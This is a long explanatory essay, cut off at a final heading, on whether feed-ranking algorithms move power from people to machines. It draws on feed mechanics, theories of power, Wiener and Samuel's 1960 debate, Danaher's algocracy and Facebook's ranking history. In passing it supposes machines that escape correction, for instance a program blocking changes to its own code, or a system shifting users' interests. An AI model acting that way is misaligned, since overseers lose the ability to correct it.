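# Do algorithms that decide what people see shift power from humans to machines?

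## What the claim says and how a feed decides

A feed is the list of posts, videos or news items a person sees when they open an app such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube or X. On nearly every large platform, software assembles this list separately for each person and each visit. The software, called a recommender system or ranking system, collects items, predicts how the person will react to each, and puts those with the best predicted reactions at the top. Related software takes posts down, suggests people to follow and orders search results. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described the distribution of online speech as "almost wholly algorithm-mediated" in *An Introduction to My Project*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University.

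Editors and broadcasters used to make many of the choices about what people see, and a reader who disliked a choice knew whom to blame. Some writers conclude that this influence is passing from identifiable people to machines. Others say it belongs to the companies that own the software, to the users whose clicks it uses, or to nobody.

### The argument and its gaps

People who think that machines are gaining power argue in roughly this way:

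1. Software makes a growing share of editorial and social decisions, such as which news a person reads and whose posts a friend sees.
2. No person makes these decisions one by one.
3. The decisions change what people think and do.
4. Therefore power passes from humans to machines.

The easiest part of the claim to support is that algorithms decide a growing share of what people see. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Narayanan traces three designs over two decades. Early platforms showed users posts from the accounts they subscribed to. Resharing then let posts spread from person to person through a network. Newer services, especially TikTok, choose posts by predicted interest and give little weight to whom the user follows. By 2023, Instagram and Facebook were moving toward this design.

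No editorial staff could work through all the data a feed collects and choose posts one by one. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan roughly estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos, and that the recorded reactions of all users together may number about a quadrillion.

It is harder to establish whether these decisions change what people think and do, because readers and ranking software influence each other. A feed might be full of angry posts because the software favours them or because readers like them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay attributes most such patterns to both, and its author doubts that researchers are close to tracing the feedback between them.

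Suppose, though, that all three premises are true. The conclusion still does not follow. A traffic light settles, thousands of times a day, which cars stop. No official picks the cars, and drivers behave differently because of the light. Few people would say that the light has taken power from city hall, since an engineer there sets the timing and can change it tomorrow, and the light only carries that timing out. To get from automated decisions to powerful machines, the argument needs two more premises:

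- No people keep control of the rule, meaning what the system aims at and how it weighs one thing against another.
- A machine can hold power, and does not merely transmit the power of the people who built or run it.

Facts about companies, such as who set the rule, who changed it, and who tried to change it and failed, can confirm or refute the premise about control. Whether a machine can hold power depends partly on facts about the machine and partly on what "power" means. Both questions are easier to answer once it is clear how a feed works.

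### How a feed puts posts in order

The software first narrows all the available content to a few hundred candidates, which it ranks later. These may be recent posts from accounts the person follows or, on a service like TikTok, posts from anyone. Speed matters more than accuracy in this step because people won't wait for a slow app.

The software then filters out posts from accounts the person has blocked, posts the person has already seen, and posts that break the platform's policies. It keeps some doubtful posts but shows them lower down, to fewer people. For instance, the platform might demote a post based on a classifier's estimate of how likely it is to be hate speech.

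For each remaining post, a statistical model predicts how the person will react. Engineers train the model on records of past behaviour to answer the question, in the words of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?" Two users count as similar mainly if they reacted similarly to the same posts. Age, language and location help with new users, who have no record yet, and matter less as the record grows. The model outputs a probability for each kind of reaction, such as a like, a comment or a reshare.

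Companies predict these reactions because they can measure them. A company may care about revenue, keeping users for years, or its reputation, but it has no good way to link a single post to any of these goals. It can record a click within seconds, so it uses engagement, the general word for such reactions, as a stand-in.

The software then combines the probabilities into one number. Each kind of reaction has a weight, which fixes how much that reaction counts:

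score(person, post) = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + … = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the predicted probability that this person reacts to this post in way i, and wᵢ is the weight of that reaction. The formula varies by platform. YouTube, for example, ranks videos by expected minutes watched rather than by probabilities. The software then sorts the posts from the highest score to the lowest, with some adjustment for variety, because one prolific account could otherwise fill the screen.

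In this example, the model predicts that a reader has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 5% for a like and 3% for a comment. A like always has weight 1, while the weight of a comment varies.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score, comment weight 1 | Score, comment weight 2.5 | Score, comment weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
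| B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.20 |

Post A comes first when both weights are 1, but raising the comment weight to 5 puts post B first, even though the posts and the reader are the same across the columns. The order flips at a comment weight (w) of 2.5, where the two scores are equal (0.10 + 0.01w = 0.05 + 0.03w).

Someone at the company chose the weight of 5, and people there also decided that likes and comments should count and that, for example, a reader's later regret should not. But no one chose post B for this reader. Whoever set the weight had probably never seen either post, and the 3% came from a model trained on the behaviour of millions of strangers. A second reader, who never comments on anything, has a comment probability of zero for both posts and will see A first at any weight. So the person who raises the weight of comments can predict that posts which draw comments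 will rank higher overall, but not which post a given reader will see first.

The division between what people decide and what is automated can also shift. Companies test changes by giving them to a random group of users and comparing that group with the rest, and they use algorithms known as contextual bandits to automate some of this testing and adjustment. When such an algorithm tunes the weights, people no longer set them directly but still choose the measure of success that guides the tuning. Outsiders will have more trouble identifying that choice.

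### Many decisions, one rule

The example has two layers, single decisions and the rule that governs them. A single decision is one automated choice, such as showing post B to this reader now. The rule sets what the system aims at and how it weights the predictions, and it applies to millions of single decisions. "Decentralisation of influence" is one way to describe the result, because the system makes these decisions for many readers at once, each from one person's history, and nobody reviews them all. But a handful of people in one company may control the rule.

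That makes it an odd form of decentralisation. The word usually suggests many independent deciders, as in the fediverse, a group of linked social networks whose operators each run their own server. On a large commercial platform, outcomes differ from person to person, but the same weights apply to everyone.

Seth Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) compares "algorithmic intermediaries", the systems through which people now reach one another, with two older kinds of intermediary. Law and language shape how whole populations deal with one another, but they change slowly and no one person controls them. A human go-between, such as Iago in *Othello*, can watch people and adapt to each of them, but only a few at a time. Algorithmic intermediaries combine the reach of law with Iago's ability to adapt, and their owners can change them quickly.

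"Decentralisation of influence" is not an established term in the literature. The closest concepts are Lazar's intermediary power, algocracy and computational authority. Algocracy, a term from A. Aneesh that John Danaher developed, means governance structured by computer algorithms. In *Computational authority in platform society*, Airoldi (2023) observes that social theory has treated power as essentially human and long paid little attention to how it works through technology. Gradual disempowerment, the permanent loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, is a related idea with a more pessimistic forecast.

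### Influence and power

Much of the dispute comes from using "influence" and "power" interchangeably. Influence means making a difference to what people see, believe or do, whether or not anyone intends it. Rain on polling day can have influence, but it has no power, which is the ability to bring about outcomes that others would not have chosen and to keep or change the arrangement that allows it.

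The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In his example, a student named Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays without any prompting. If Dahl asks him to read it, the chance is still 1 in 100, so Dahl has exercised no power. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in 100. The amount of power is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

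The same subtraction works for a feed. A system that accurately predicts what people would have read anyway scores zero on Dahl's measure, although accurate prediction is often mistaken for power. The measure also needs a baseline, and people can disagree about which one to use for feeds. One candidate is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. But chronological order is also a rule, which favours accounts that post often and leaves much unseen. Instagram reported that before it introduced ranking in 2016, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one therefore measures the effect of one arrangement against another, which may be quite different from the effect of having a feed at all.

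Two features of Dahl's definition limit what it can settle about machines. He uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, and his number does not depend on what A intends, so it measures influence in the broad sense. He also limits the definition to people and their groups, offices and governments, which leaves out machines. He does this to keep his task manageable, and acknowledges that people ordinarily speak of inanimate objects as having power too. His article therefore gives no argument that a machine could not have power.

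In *Power* (2005; first edition 1974), Steven Lukes objects to studying power only by counting who wins open disputes, because some disputes never start. He cites Floyd Hunter's 1953 study of an American city, which Hunter called Regional City, where the men who controlled the clubs and civic associations kept down public discussion of every issue they had not approved. An observer who tallied votes there would have found little conflict and concluded that nobody dominated anybody. Lukes also counts it as power when people consent because someone has shaped what they want. *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) gives his underlying definition of exercising power over people as affecting them in ways that go against their interests.

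On this view, contented users may still be subject to power if ranking has hidden certain subjects from them or shaped the tastes it then serves. Nobody has to intend this. Lukes quotes Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two earlier critics of Dahl's school, who held that a group has power when it raises barriers to public debate "consciously or unconsciously". A company whose ranking weights push dull but important subjects down the feed could therefore have power over its users even if nobody there had thought about those subjects. But someone has to say what the users' interests are. If a person enjoys two hours of videos every evening and an outsider says this is contrary to her interests, we can't settle the disagreement from the definition alone.

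### Where the influence may have gone

Lazar makes the most careful case that machines themselves can exercise power, but he restricts it. When he writes that an algorithmic intermediary exercises power, he ordinarily means that it enables the people who design or deploy it to do so. He allows that an AI system itself exercises power when its decisions materially affect people's prospects, options and attitudes in ways that its designers and deployers could not foresee and control beforehand. His main example is a chatbot trained on a long and partly conflicting list of principles. During training, one copy of the model ranks possible answers against those principles, and the rankings shape how the finished chatbot responds. The model thus does much of the interpreting without human input, and the result limits what users can get from the chatbot. Lazar adds that the company and the system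 can exercise power at the same time, and that none of this makes the system morally responsible.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treat agency as a matter of degree in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They list four characteristics that make a system more agentic: it can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world with no human in between, it acts as if it pursued a measurable objective, and it plans over long periods. A ranking feed has the first two to a high degree and plainly has a measurable objective. It ranks lower on planning if it only predicts the next reaction, although Chan and colleagues note that even a simple predictive system can, depending on its training, come to shift users' interests instead of predicting them better. They use the word "agency" to deny that developers have full control, but insist that people remain responsible.

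However, operators' inability to foresee what a system will do is a weak test of whether the system has power. A lottery that picks conscripts affects their lives enormously, and its operators cannot foresee a single name. Lazar can reply that a feed perceives its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, whereas a lottery does not. That difference is real, but it doesn't address the second half of power, the ability to keep or change the arrangement. A feed that works like the example above cannot stop an engineer from rewriting its weights. It has a great deal of influence, but the case for calling it powerful is weak on this evidence.

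The main reason to think power lies with a feed's owners is that they can change its weights. Laura Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, argues that companies' business models drive the choices of the people who design feeds. Lazar points out that one person can change how billions of people deal with one another, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he had Facebook reduce the spread of polarising political posts. Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects that engineers have very little control over the effects of their systems. In one of his simulations, a 10% cut in the chance that users see a post barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. His objection is sound, but it applies only to control over results. Owners are still the only ones who can set the weights, even when they can't predict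 the effects.

Users have a claim as well, because every prediction is based on their behaviour. They also have some choice of rule, since X offers a "Following" feed as one of its two main feeds, according to the R Street Institute (2025), a Washington think tank. Some users also gain power over others, because a manipulative post usually comes from a person, or someone's bot, and the feed provides them with an audience. But supplying data gives users little control, because most of the data consists of swipes and pauses that people make without much thought, and no user can vote on what a pause should count for.

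The remaining possibility is that nobody holds the influence. The standard comparison is traffic, where each driver chooses a route, nobody chooses the jam, and a new road can slow everyone down. Feeds produce similar effects when authors learn what spreads and write more of it, readers respond, and engineers train the model on the responses. Lazar resists applying this comparison to the feed's rule. He argues that a few executives can revise a feed, whereas nobody can revise a language by decree. "Nobody" is a fair answer for most single decisions and many side effects, but it is much less convincing as an answer to who controls the rule.

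### Four questions to ask of any case

The answer may differ between platforms, and between years on the same platform. Four questions help to place a particular episode.

1. Who chose? If no person made the single decision, someone may have set the weight behind it, or the measure by which software tuned the weight.
2. What changed? The answer should give the difference in what people saw, believed or did, and the arrangement that serves as the baseline.
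3. Who could have overridden it? An override is a human intervention that changes the rule or reverses single decisions. Delegation means handing a decision to software while formally keeping the right to take it back, and a right that nobody has the knowledge, the time or the commercial freedom to use may exist only on paper.
4. Whose ends did it serve? A change can raise a company's revenue, please users in the moment, help one political side or defeat the purpose of the people who made it.

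## 1948 to 2016: the first arguments that deciding machines take power

The fear that machines might rule people is older than the electronic computer. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler imagined machines that conquer mankind by using people as their organs. On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* ran a review of *Cybernetics*, the book in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a common science of control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer was Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, had trained in mathematical logic. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, describes the review as the newspaper's first account of cybernetics.

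### The governing machine

Dubarle's article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in full, starts from devices that engineers had already built or expected to build soon. One aimed anti-aircraft guns. It used the type of aeroplane, its path so far and the fact that the pilot knew he was under fire to calculate where the plane would most probably be a moment later. Dubarle asked whether a machine could do the same for a society. It would collect figures on production and markets, add what was known of average human psychology, and work out what would probably happen next and which decision would be best. He called this a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine.

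He used game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of players who each choose a strategy against the others, to explain what such a machine would do to politics. A state with a governing machine would be the best-informed player in every game and the only one coordinating all the games. Everyone else would have to choose between ruin and cooperating with the state's plan, and the state would not need violence to enforce it.

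Dubarle did not expect this soon, because in human affairs the rules change as the players react to results. As an example, he pointed to the American election a few weeks earlier, which the Gallup poll had predicted wrongly. He thought prediction could become stable only if most people were too ignorant to react, so that skilled players could exploit them, or if people willingly left their decisions to a few privileged players. Either way, he feared a world state that would use deliberate injustice to secure the "statistical happiness of the masses".

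In Dubarle's scenario, the state holds the power. The machine only makes predictions, which give officials an advantage over everyone without them. His second route to stability is closer to what happens with a feed because it depends on delegation.

Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), quoted the review at length and shared its alarm, but he thought the machine was far too crude to rule by itself. He worried that one person or a small group might use such machines to tighten their control over everyone else. Leaders might even do this without the machines, through political methods as narrow and as indifferent to human possibilities as a mechanism. He believed that both sides in the Cold War already had a governing machine of this sort, made up of game theory and "a machine-like group of men devoted to the formation of policy". Triclot, in *Has the cyber-world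 become a reality?*, lists the idea that governing machines are an illusion among the principles of Wiener's politics. That is fair for a machine that rules by itself, but Wiener plainly took seriously the danger of people using machines, or machine-like methods, to control others.

Wiener also warned against letting unexamined machines make decisions. A machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. A father wishes on it for money and receives the money as compensation for his son's death. "Woe to us if we let it decide our conduct", Wiener wrote of such a machine, unless we have first checked the principles it acts on. A machine that learns, on the other hand, need not reach decisions that people would accept. His example was a chess machine that learns from its games. If its builders fix the rules of chess, it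 can only get better or worse at chess, but if learning can also change the rules, it may turn without notice into a machine that does something else.

Wiener applied his argument about machines to organisations too. When a bureau, an army or a corporation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it hardly matters that the parts are flesh and blood. If he was right, it is harder to say whether machines or companies hold power, because a company whose staff all follow a fixed measure of success can pursue it as literally as its software does.

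### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Ten years later Wiener was more worried about the machines themselves. In a lecture in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he disputed the common reassurance that people can always step in and change what a machine does because nothing comes out of it that they have not put in. He granted that people could probably understand any machine they built if they had enough time. But he argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

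Wiener's main evidence came from checkers. A simple game-playing program gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, then plays the move with the highest total, much as a feed shows the post with the highest score. A learning program also reviews past games to find the weights that best fit the wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could clearly outplay their programmer. The programmer still chose the goal and the factors, but could not foresee the tactics, because the weights came from past games.

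Wiener added that an off switch is not enough, because the operator has to know when to use it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles and still be unable to stand, because he gets no signal about the position of his limbs. Similarly, a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a fast machine they cannot interrupt in time should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. A machine trained on war games, for instance, might win on points and destroy the country it was meant to defend.

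The reply came from Arthur Samuel, an IBM expert who had a checkers program of his own. Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (*Fortune*, 1964) includes a photograph of him playing against it in 1959. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* gives the core of his answer, from *Science* of 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, its output contains only what people put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. The general press also carried IBM's view. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper article headlined "IBM Experts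 Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World".

Samuel did not change his mind. In comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that machines have no independent will and endanger people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel observed that computers had become far more complex since then, but he thought the conclusion still held.

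### Control in principle and control in practice

Samuel and Wiener could both be right, because they were largely answering different questions. Samuel explained where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener asked whether people can correct it in time. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions is compatible with Wiener's point, because a weight that a program works out from a thousand games follows from the programmer's instructions, though he may never have imagined it. Tracing a bad weight back to the programmer helps settle who is responsible, but it doesn't help anyone notice the weight before it does damage.

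Control in practice therefore takes more than the formal right to intervene. Someone has to be watching, understand what they see soon enough to act, and know what to change. Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology, liked to tell a story about the astronaut John Glenn, who met all three conditions. When his spacecraft's automatic controls began to malfunction, Glenn insisted on steering by hand and sent the message "Let man take over!" He was a trained pilot sitting inside the one machine he had to watch. No one is in that position with software that makes millions of decisions an hour for people its operators never meet.

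The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote about the idea of technology out of control in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) cites the book for two remarks from that decade. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought people were becoming servants of the machine they had built to serve them. The microbiologist René Dubos said that technology cannot escape human control in theory, "but in practice it is proceeding on an essentially independent course". Both were talking about technology as a whole, so the loss of control they described is more likely to come from dependence than from the speed of any one machine. A city that has spread out around the car could in theory give up cars tomorrow, but no single official could order it and almost everyone would suffer. A right to switch something off can lose its practical value in the same way, even when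 everyone understands how the thing works.

Still, Wiener's examples prove less than he wanted. His factory owner had six months to count his bottles, and his problem was careless stock-keeping more than the machine's speed. People can often regain control by slowing a system down, checking samples of its output or setting limits in advance. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener himself said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", which people can do something about. Losing control is also different from handing it over. A driver who brakes too late has lost control of the car, but we wouldn't say the car has power over him.

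### Whether power needs a will

Samuel treated a machine's lack of a will as decisive. It does rule out some dangers, because a machine that wants nothing cannot hate or envy anyone or plan a coup for its own benefit. But Wiener's war machine does its damage without wanting anything, so lacking a will does not guarantee that a machine is safe. It is less clear whether a machine needs a will to have power.

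Neither Dahl's measure nor Lukes's account requires the powerful party to intend the particular result. Samuel could fairly answer that both accounts are about people, and people who harm others without noticing can be told about it and decide to stop. On this view, a party can have power without intending a result, but only if it is able to form intentions.

The checkers program suggests a better test, which is whether a machine can keep the arrangement in place. The program beat its programmer, and he could not say in advance how it would do so. Yet he could change its goal, delete its record of past games or switch it off, and it could not prevent any of this. It therefore lacked the second half of power. A program that could keep the arrangement in place, for example by blocking changes to its own code, would be a serious problem for its owners whether or not it wanted anything. So Samuel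 was probably right that the machines of 1960 held no power, but his reason was not the best one. When people keep a machine running because they profit from it or dare not be without it, the fact that it stays in place is better evidence of their power, or of their dependence, than of any power in the machine.

Wiener went further by comparing machines to slaves. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible. He imagined a clever Greek slave who steered his duller Roman owner instead of obeying him. The comparison explains how someone can guide his formal owner, but it is weaker as an argument about machines, because the Greek had interests of his own and Samuel disputed that machines have any.

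### Rule by software without a ruler

By 1980 governments were using Dubarle's phrase in a more ordinary way. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the French civil service school ENA, wrote in *Le Monde* that France had 120,000 automated databases and that the average French person appeared in 200 of them. *Règne machinal* reprints both his article and Dubarle's. Kalfon did not believe that these "governing machines" governed, since people always framed the questions the machines answered. He objected that officials could hide behind the machine and disclaim responsibility, which he called an abandonment of freedom. He also saw that computers were closing the gaps that slow paperwork had left for people to slip through. Pièces et main d'œuvre, the group behind the reprint, writes both that the machine now governs us and that technocrats hide behind it. These claims differ on who rules, but people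 still often make them together.

The sociologist A. Aneesh named this kind of rule "algocracy" in work on labour migration from 2006 onward. According to Danaher, Aneesh compares three ways of organising people. Prices shape and limit what people do in a market, laws and regulations do so in a bureaucracy, and algorithms do so in an algocracy. The three usually overlap, as when a tax office uses software to run its audits.

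Aneesh's term "algocracy" is useful because it describes control that requires no one to give orders. A clerk can read a regulation and decide to ignore it. But if an online form has no box for her case, she has nothing to disobey, and she may not even learn that someone left the box out. The term describes how a system works, not who set it up, so calling an organisation an algocracy does not show that algorithms hold power in it.

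### Danaher's threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher turned the description into an argument about political legitimacy, which public decisions need if they are to bind people rightfully. He is concerned with opacity, meaning that people cannot follow the reasons behind a decision even when they know that a system made it. He sets aside the familiar complaint that systems collect data in secret, and he is not describing computers that seize control of government and serve their own interests.

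His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. The more such procedures rely on algorithmic systems, the less room people have to do either.
3. Therefore reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If we judge a government only by its results, it seems we must give power to whichever group gets the best results. Estlund objects that a government must justify its decisions in terms its people can understand. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms and expects the problem to be worse.

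Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. People traditionally stocked warehouses by type, with books in one place and furniture in another. Amazon's "chaotic storage" system puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so workers can find it only by following a route that software has plotted. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, but no one can remember where everything is, so everyone defers to the system. He fears that public administration could go the same way by small steps, each sensible because the new system is faster or more accurate than the old one.

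Danaher gives three reasons to doubt an obvious objection to the second premise, that engineers could simply build systems people understand. Trade secrets and official secrecy protect many systems. Machine learning produces rules that even its programmers may be unable to explain, and making such systems easier to interpret seems to have drawbacks. Each new algorithm also sits on top of others by different teams, so a result may depend on interactions among many programs. Danaher acknowledges that a legislature could remove the first obstacle, which is legal, though he expects powerful interests to resist. The other two are technical, and how serious they are depends on the system.

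Danaher also rejects the objection that people need only a rough idea of how a system works, for example that the software picks out likely tax evaders. He argues that if officials are to treat citizens as moral equals, citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors that led to a decision, though not every line of code.

The first premise is more open to attack. Some people judge a procedure only by its results, and they would accept an incomprehensible system that caught more tax cheats and fewer innocent people. Danaher answers that this view could also justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. That is a good reason to care about more than results, but it does not show that comprehension matters, because someone can condemn cruelty and still accept a fair system they cannot understand. Danaher himself weighs results and procedures together, so his view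 allows a large enough improvement in results to outweigh some loss of understanding.

Bureaucracies are opaque too, since no citizen understands all the reasoning behind the decisions that affect her, and everyone already relies on experts. Danaher accepts this but does not think it is worth preserving, and he adds that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. But if existing government already falls short of his standard, algorithms worsen an existing problem, and the fair comparison is with real offices, including their unexplained refusals. Danaher also allows that human experts may know more than they can explain, which is close to what critics say about machine learning.

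### Why he expects no way out

Danaher considers two responses, resistance and accommodation. Resistance would mean blocking and dismantling algorithmic systems, which he doubts is practical when the technology is everywhere and easy to overlook. He also doubts that it is desirable, because algorithms can help understaffed tax offices find evasion that people would miss and help electricity grids make better use of renewable energy. He takes seriously Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities from officials' prejudices, but notes that programmers may build the same prejudices into the code.

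Accommodation means keeping the systems while preserving a real role for people. Danaher examines four proposals.

| Proposal | How it would help | Why Danaher doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A person checks or overrides automated decisions | Reviewers may not understand the system, and if they do, citizens depend on a new expert elite |
| Enhancing human abilities | Drugs or implants help ordinary people follow complex decisions | Modest improvements would not be enough, and the technology is uncertain |
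| Watching the authorities | Citizens record officials with their own cameras and devices | Recordings supply data but do not explain an algorithm |
| Partnership with algorithms | Each person has software that interprets other software | People would depend on whoever makes it, and may simply defer to it |

Human review already had some legal force when Danaher wrote. The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Danaher worried that such a right may produce reviewers who approve results they have no means of questioning.

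He tests the idea of partnership on chess, where teams of humans and computers were then said to play better than either alone. The best teams did not have the strongest human players, who tended to second-guess the computer too often. If teams succeed by deferring to the software, giving everyone a software partner could speed up the loss of participation it was meant to prevent. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, while much of politics is an argument about what should count as success, so results from chess may be a poor guide to public decisions.

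Danaher thinks the most promising answer is for the law to permit only systems that the ablest people can understand, and for enhancement to bring more people up to that level. He is not optimistic, mainly because the enhancement technology may not arrive in time or reach everyone. His pessimism is therefore more convincing about full understanding by every citizen than about cruder safeguards, such as courts that can overturn a result or elections that can remove the government that bought the system.

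### Losing legitimacy and losing power

Even if Danaher is right, his conclusion is about whether authority is legitimate, and a government can lose legitimacy without losing power. Suppose a tax office chooses whom to audit with software it cannot explain. Its audits may be harder to justify, but the office still carries them out, collects the money and can cancel the software contract.

Danaher anticipates a version of this objection. A critic might say that there is always an elite behind an algorithm, so the real threat comes from the people who design and commission it. Danaher replies that even the designers may stop understanding the system, and that rule by a small group of programmers would not be reassuring anyway. In the second reply, he concedes that power may have passed from some people to others. Only the first reply suggests a loss of human control, and there he repeats Wiener's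 point that people may fail to understand a machine in time to correct it.

The tax office also shows how one kind of loss could lead to the other. Danaher distinguishes systems that act only when a person asks, systems that act by themselves but that a person can override, and systems that leave people out. An office may believe it has the second kind, but if its staff cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones and would have to defend every override to a superior, they will probably approve nearly everything. They would still have the formal power to decide, but the choice of whom to audit would in practice depend on the software and whoever maintains it. The argument from legitimacy cannot show whether this has happened. Someone would need to count how often staff overrule the system and check what happens when they do.

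Danaher wrote about public bodies that can coerce people, for example by taxing or imprisoning them. A social media company cannot do that, and a user who dislikes its ranking can close the app. Applying his argument to feeds therefore requires showing that control over what people read and whom they reach is enough like public authority to need the same justification.

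## 2009 to 2021: Facebook hands the choice of news to ranking software

Facebook had nearly three billion users in 2021, more than any country has citizens. Users spent most of their time there on News Feed, its personalised list of posts (Hagey and Horwitz, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, 2021).

Outsiders also know more about decisions inside Facebook than inside most of its rivals. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager on its civic integrity team, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and news organisations obtained the redacted copies that her lawyers gave Congress. The documents, known as the Facebook Papers, include memos, test results and arguments among staff. They are a partial record because Haugen, a critic of the company, selected them. The memos also give their writers' opinions, which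 managers may not have shared.

News Feed once listed posts in chronological order. Accounts of the company usually say it started ranking them in 2009. In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the order depended on signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post.

By May 2018, few people at Facebook still questioned ranking. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a staff presentation from that month titled "Is Ranking Good?" The presentation's author answered "probably" and added that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous". The author wrote that people preferred ranked feeds and used Facebook less as soon as the company switched ranking off. But ranking was meant to increase use, so a drop in use does not prove that people were worse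 off without it.

The same employee thought ranking had changed friendship on the site. Good ranking hides posts from people a user has little in common with, so users have little reason to turn down a friend request. A "friend" becomes someone who might one day share something interesting. People post fewer personal things to such an audience, and bad content can travel farther through the larger network. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, but if the employee was right, ranking had an important effect that nobody at Facebook had chosen.

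### Trending Topics

In 2014 Facebook added Trending, a list of news topics, and employed people to select the topics and write short descriptions. In May 2016 a news report alleged that the feature suppressed conservative news. Abutaleb reported in *Facebook changes 'Trending' feature to rely less on human editors* (2016) that Republican members of Congress had demanded more transparency and that Facebook said an internal investigation had found no evidence of bias.

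On 26 August Facebook announced that it would automate more of the process. It laid off the 19 curators and seven copyeditors who had run the feature, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*. Facebook said in its announcement, *Search FYI*, that it was automating because writing summaries by hand made it hard to offer Trending in more countries, and because automation would let the team make "fewer individual decisions about topics".

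Two days later, the name of Megyn Kelly, a Fox News anchor, was trending because of a false story that Fox had fired her for supporting Hillary Clinton. The story stayed on the trending list from Sunday evening until early Monday and collected 200,000 likes.

Facebook had kept some people to screen the topics, and Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* reports the company's explanation that its editors had mistaken the story for a legitimate one. So the story had passed a human check, although many people took the incident as proof that software could not replace editors. The old process may have worked better because the staff had to summarise every story, which is hard to do without reading it. The problem also continued after that weekend. Fortune (2016) reported that *The Washington Post* recorded the trending stories every hour, and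 that Trending later featured a page claiming that "controlled explosions" had brought down the World Trade Center.

Facebook gave up the daily work of choosing and describing topics. It kept the guidelines, the final check that a topic matched a real event, and the signals the software used, such as a sharp rise in mentions, a user's location and the pages the user had liked. It could also rewrite the software. Gizmodo had found earlier in 2016 that about six engineers wrote and updated the Trending algorithm. Facebook's *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (2017) explains that the company changed the list in January 2017 so that everyone in a region would see the same topics.

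In *Facebook's algorithms give it more editorial responsibility* (Koene, 2016), Ansgar Koene argued that software can only choose between posts by applying a set of values, and that a designer has to decide those values or select the data they come from. He concluded that the algorithms made Facebook more responsible for editorial choices, a conclusion the company wanted to avoid. He was right about responsibility, but he left out one advantage of automation for Facebook. It is harder to accuse the company of bias when no curator chose the story. Kalfon had complained in 1980 that officials could hide behind their databases in the same way.

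### The weights of 2018

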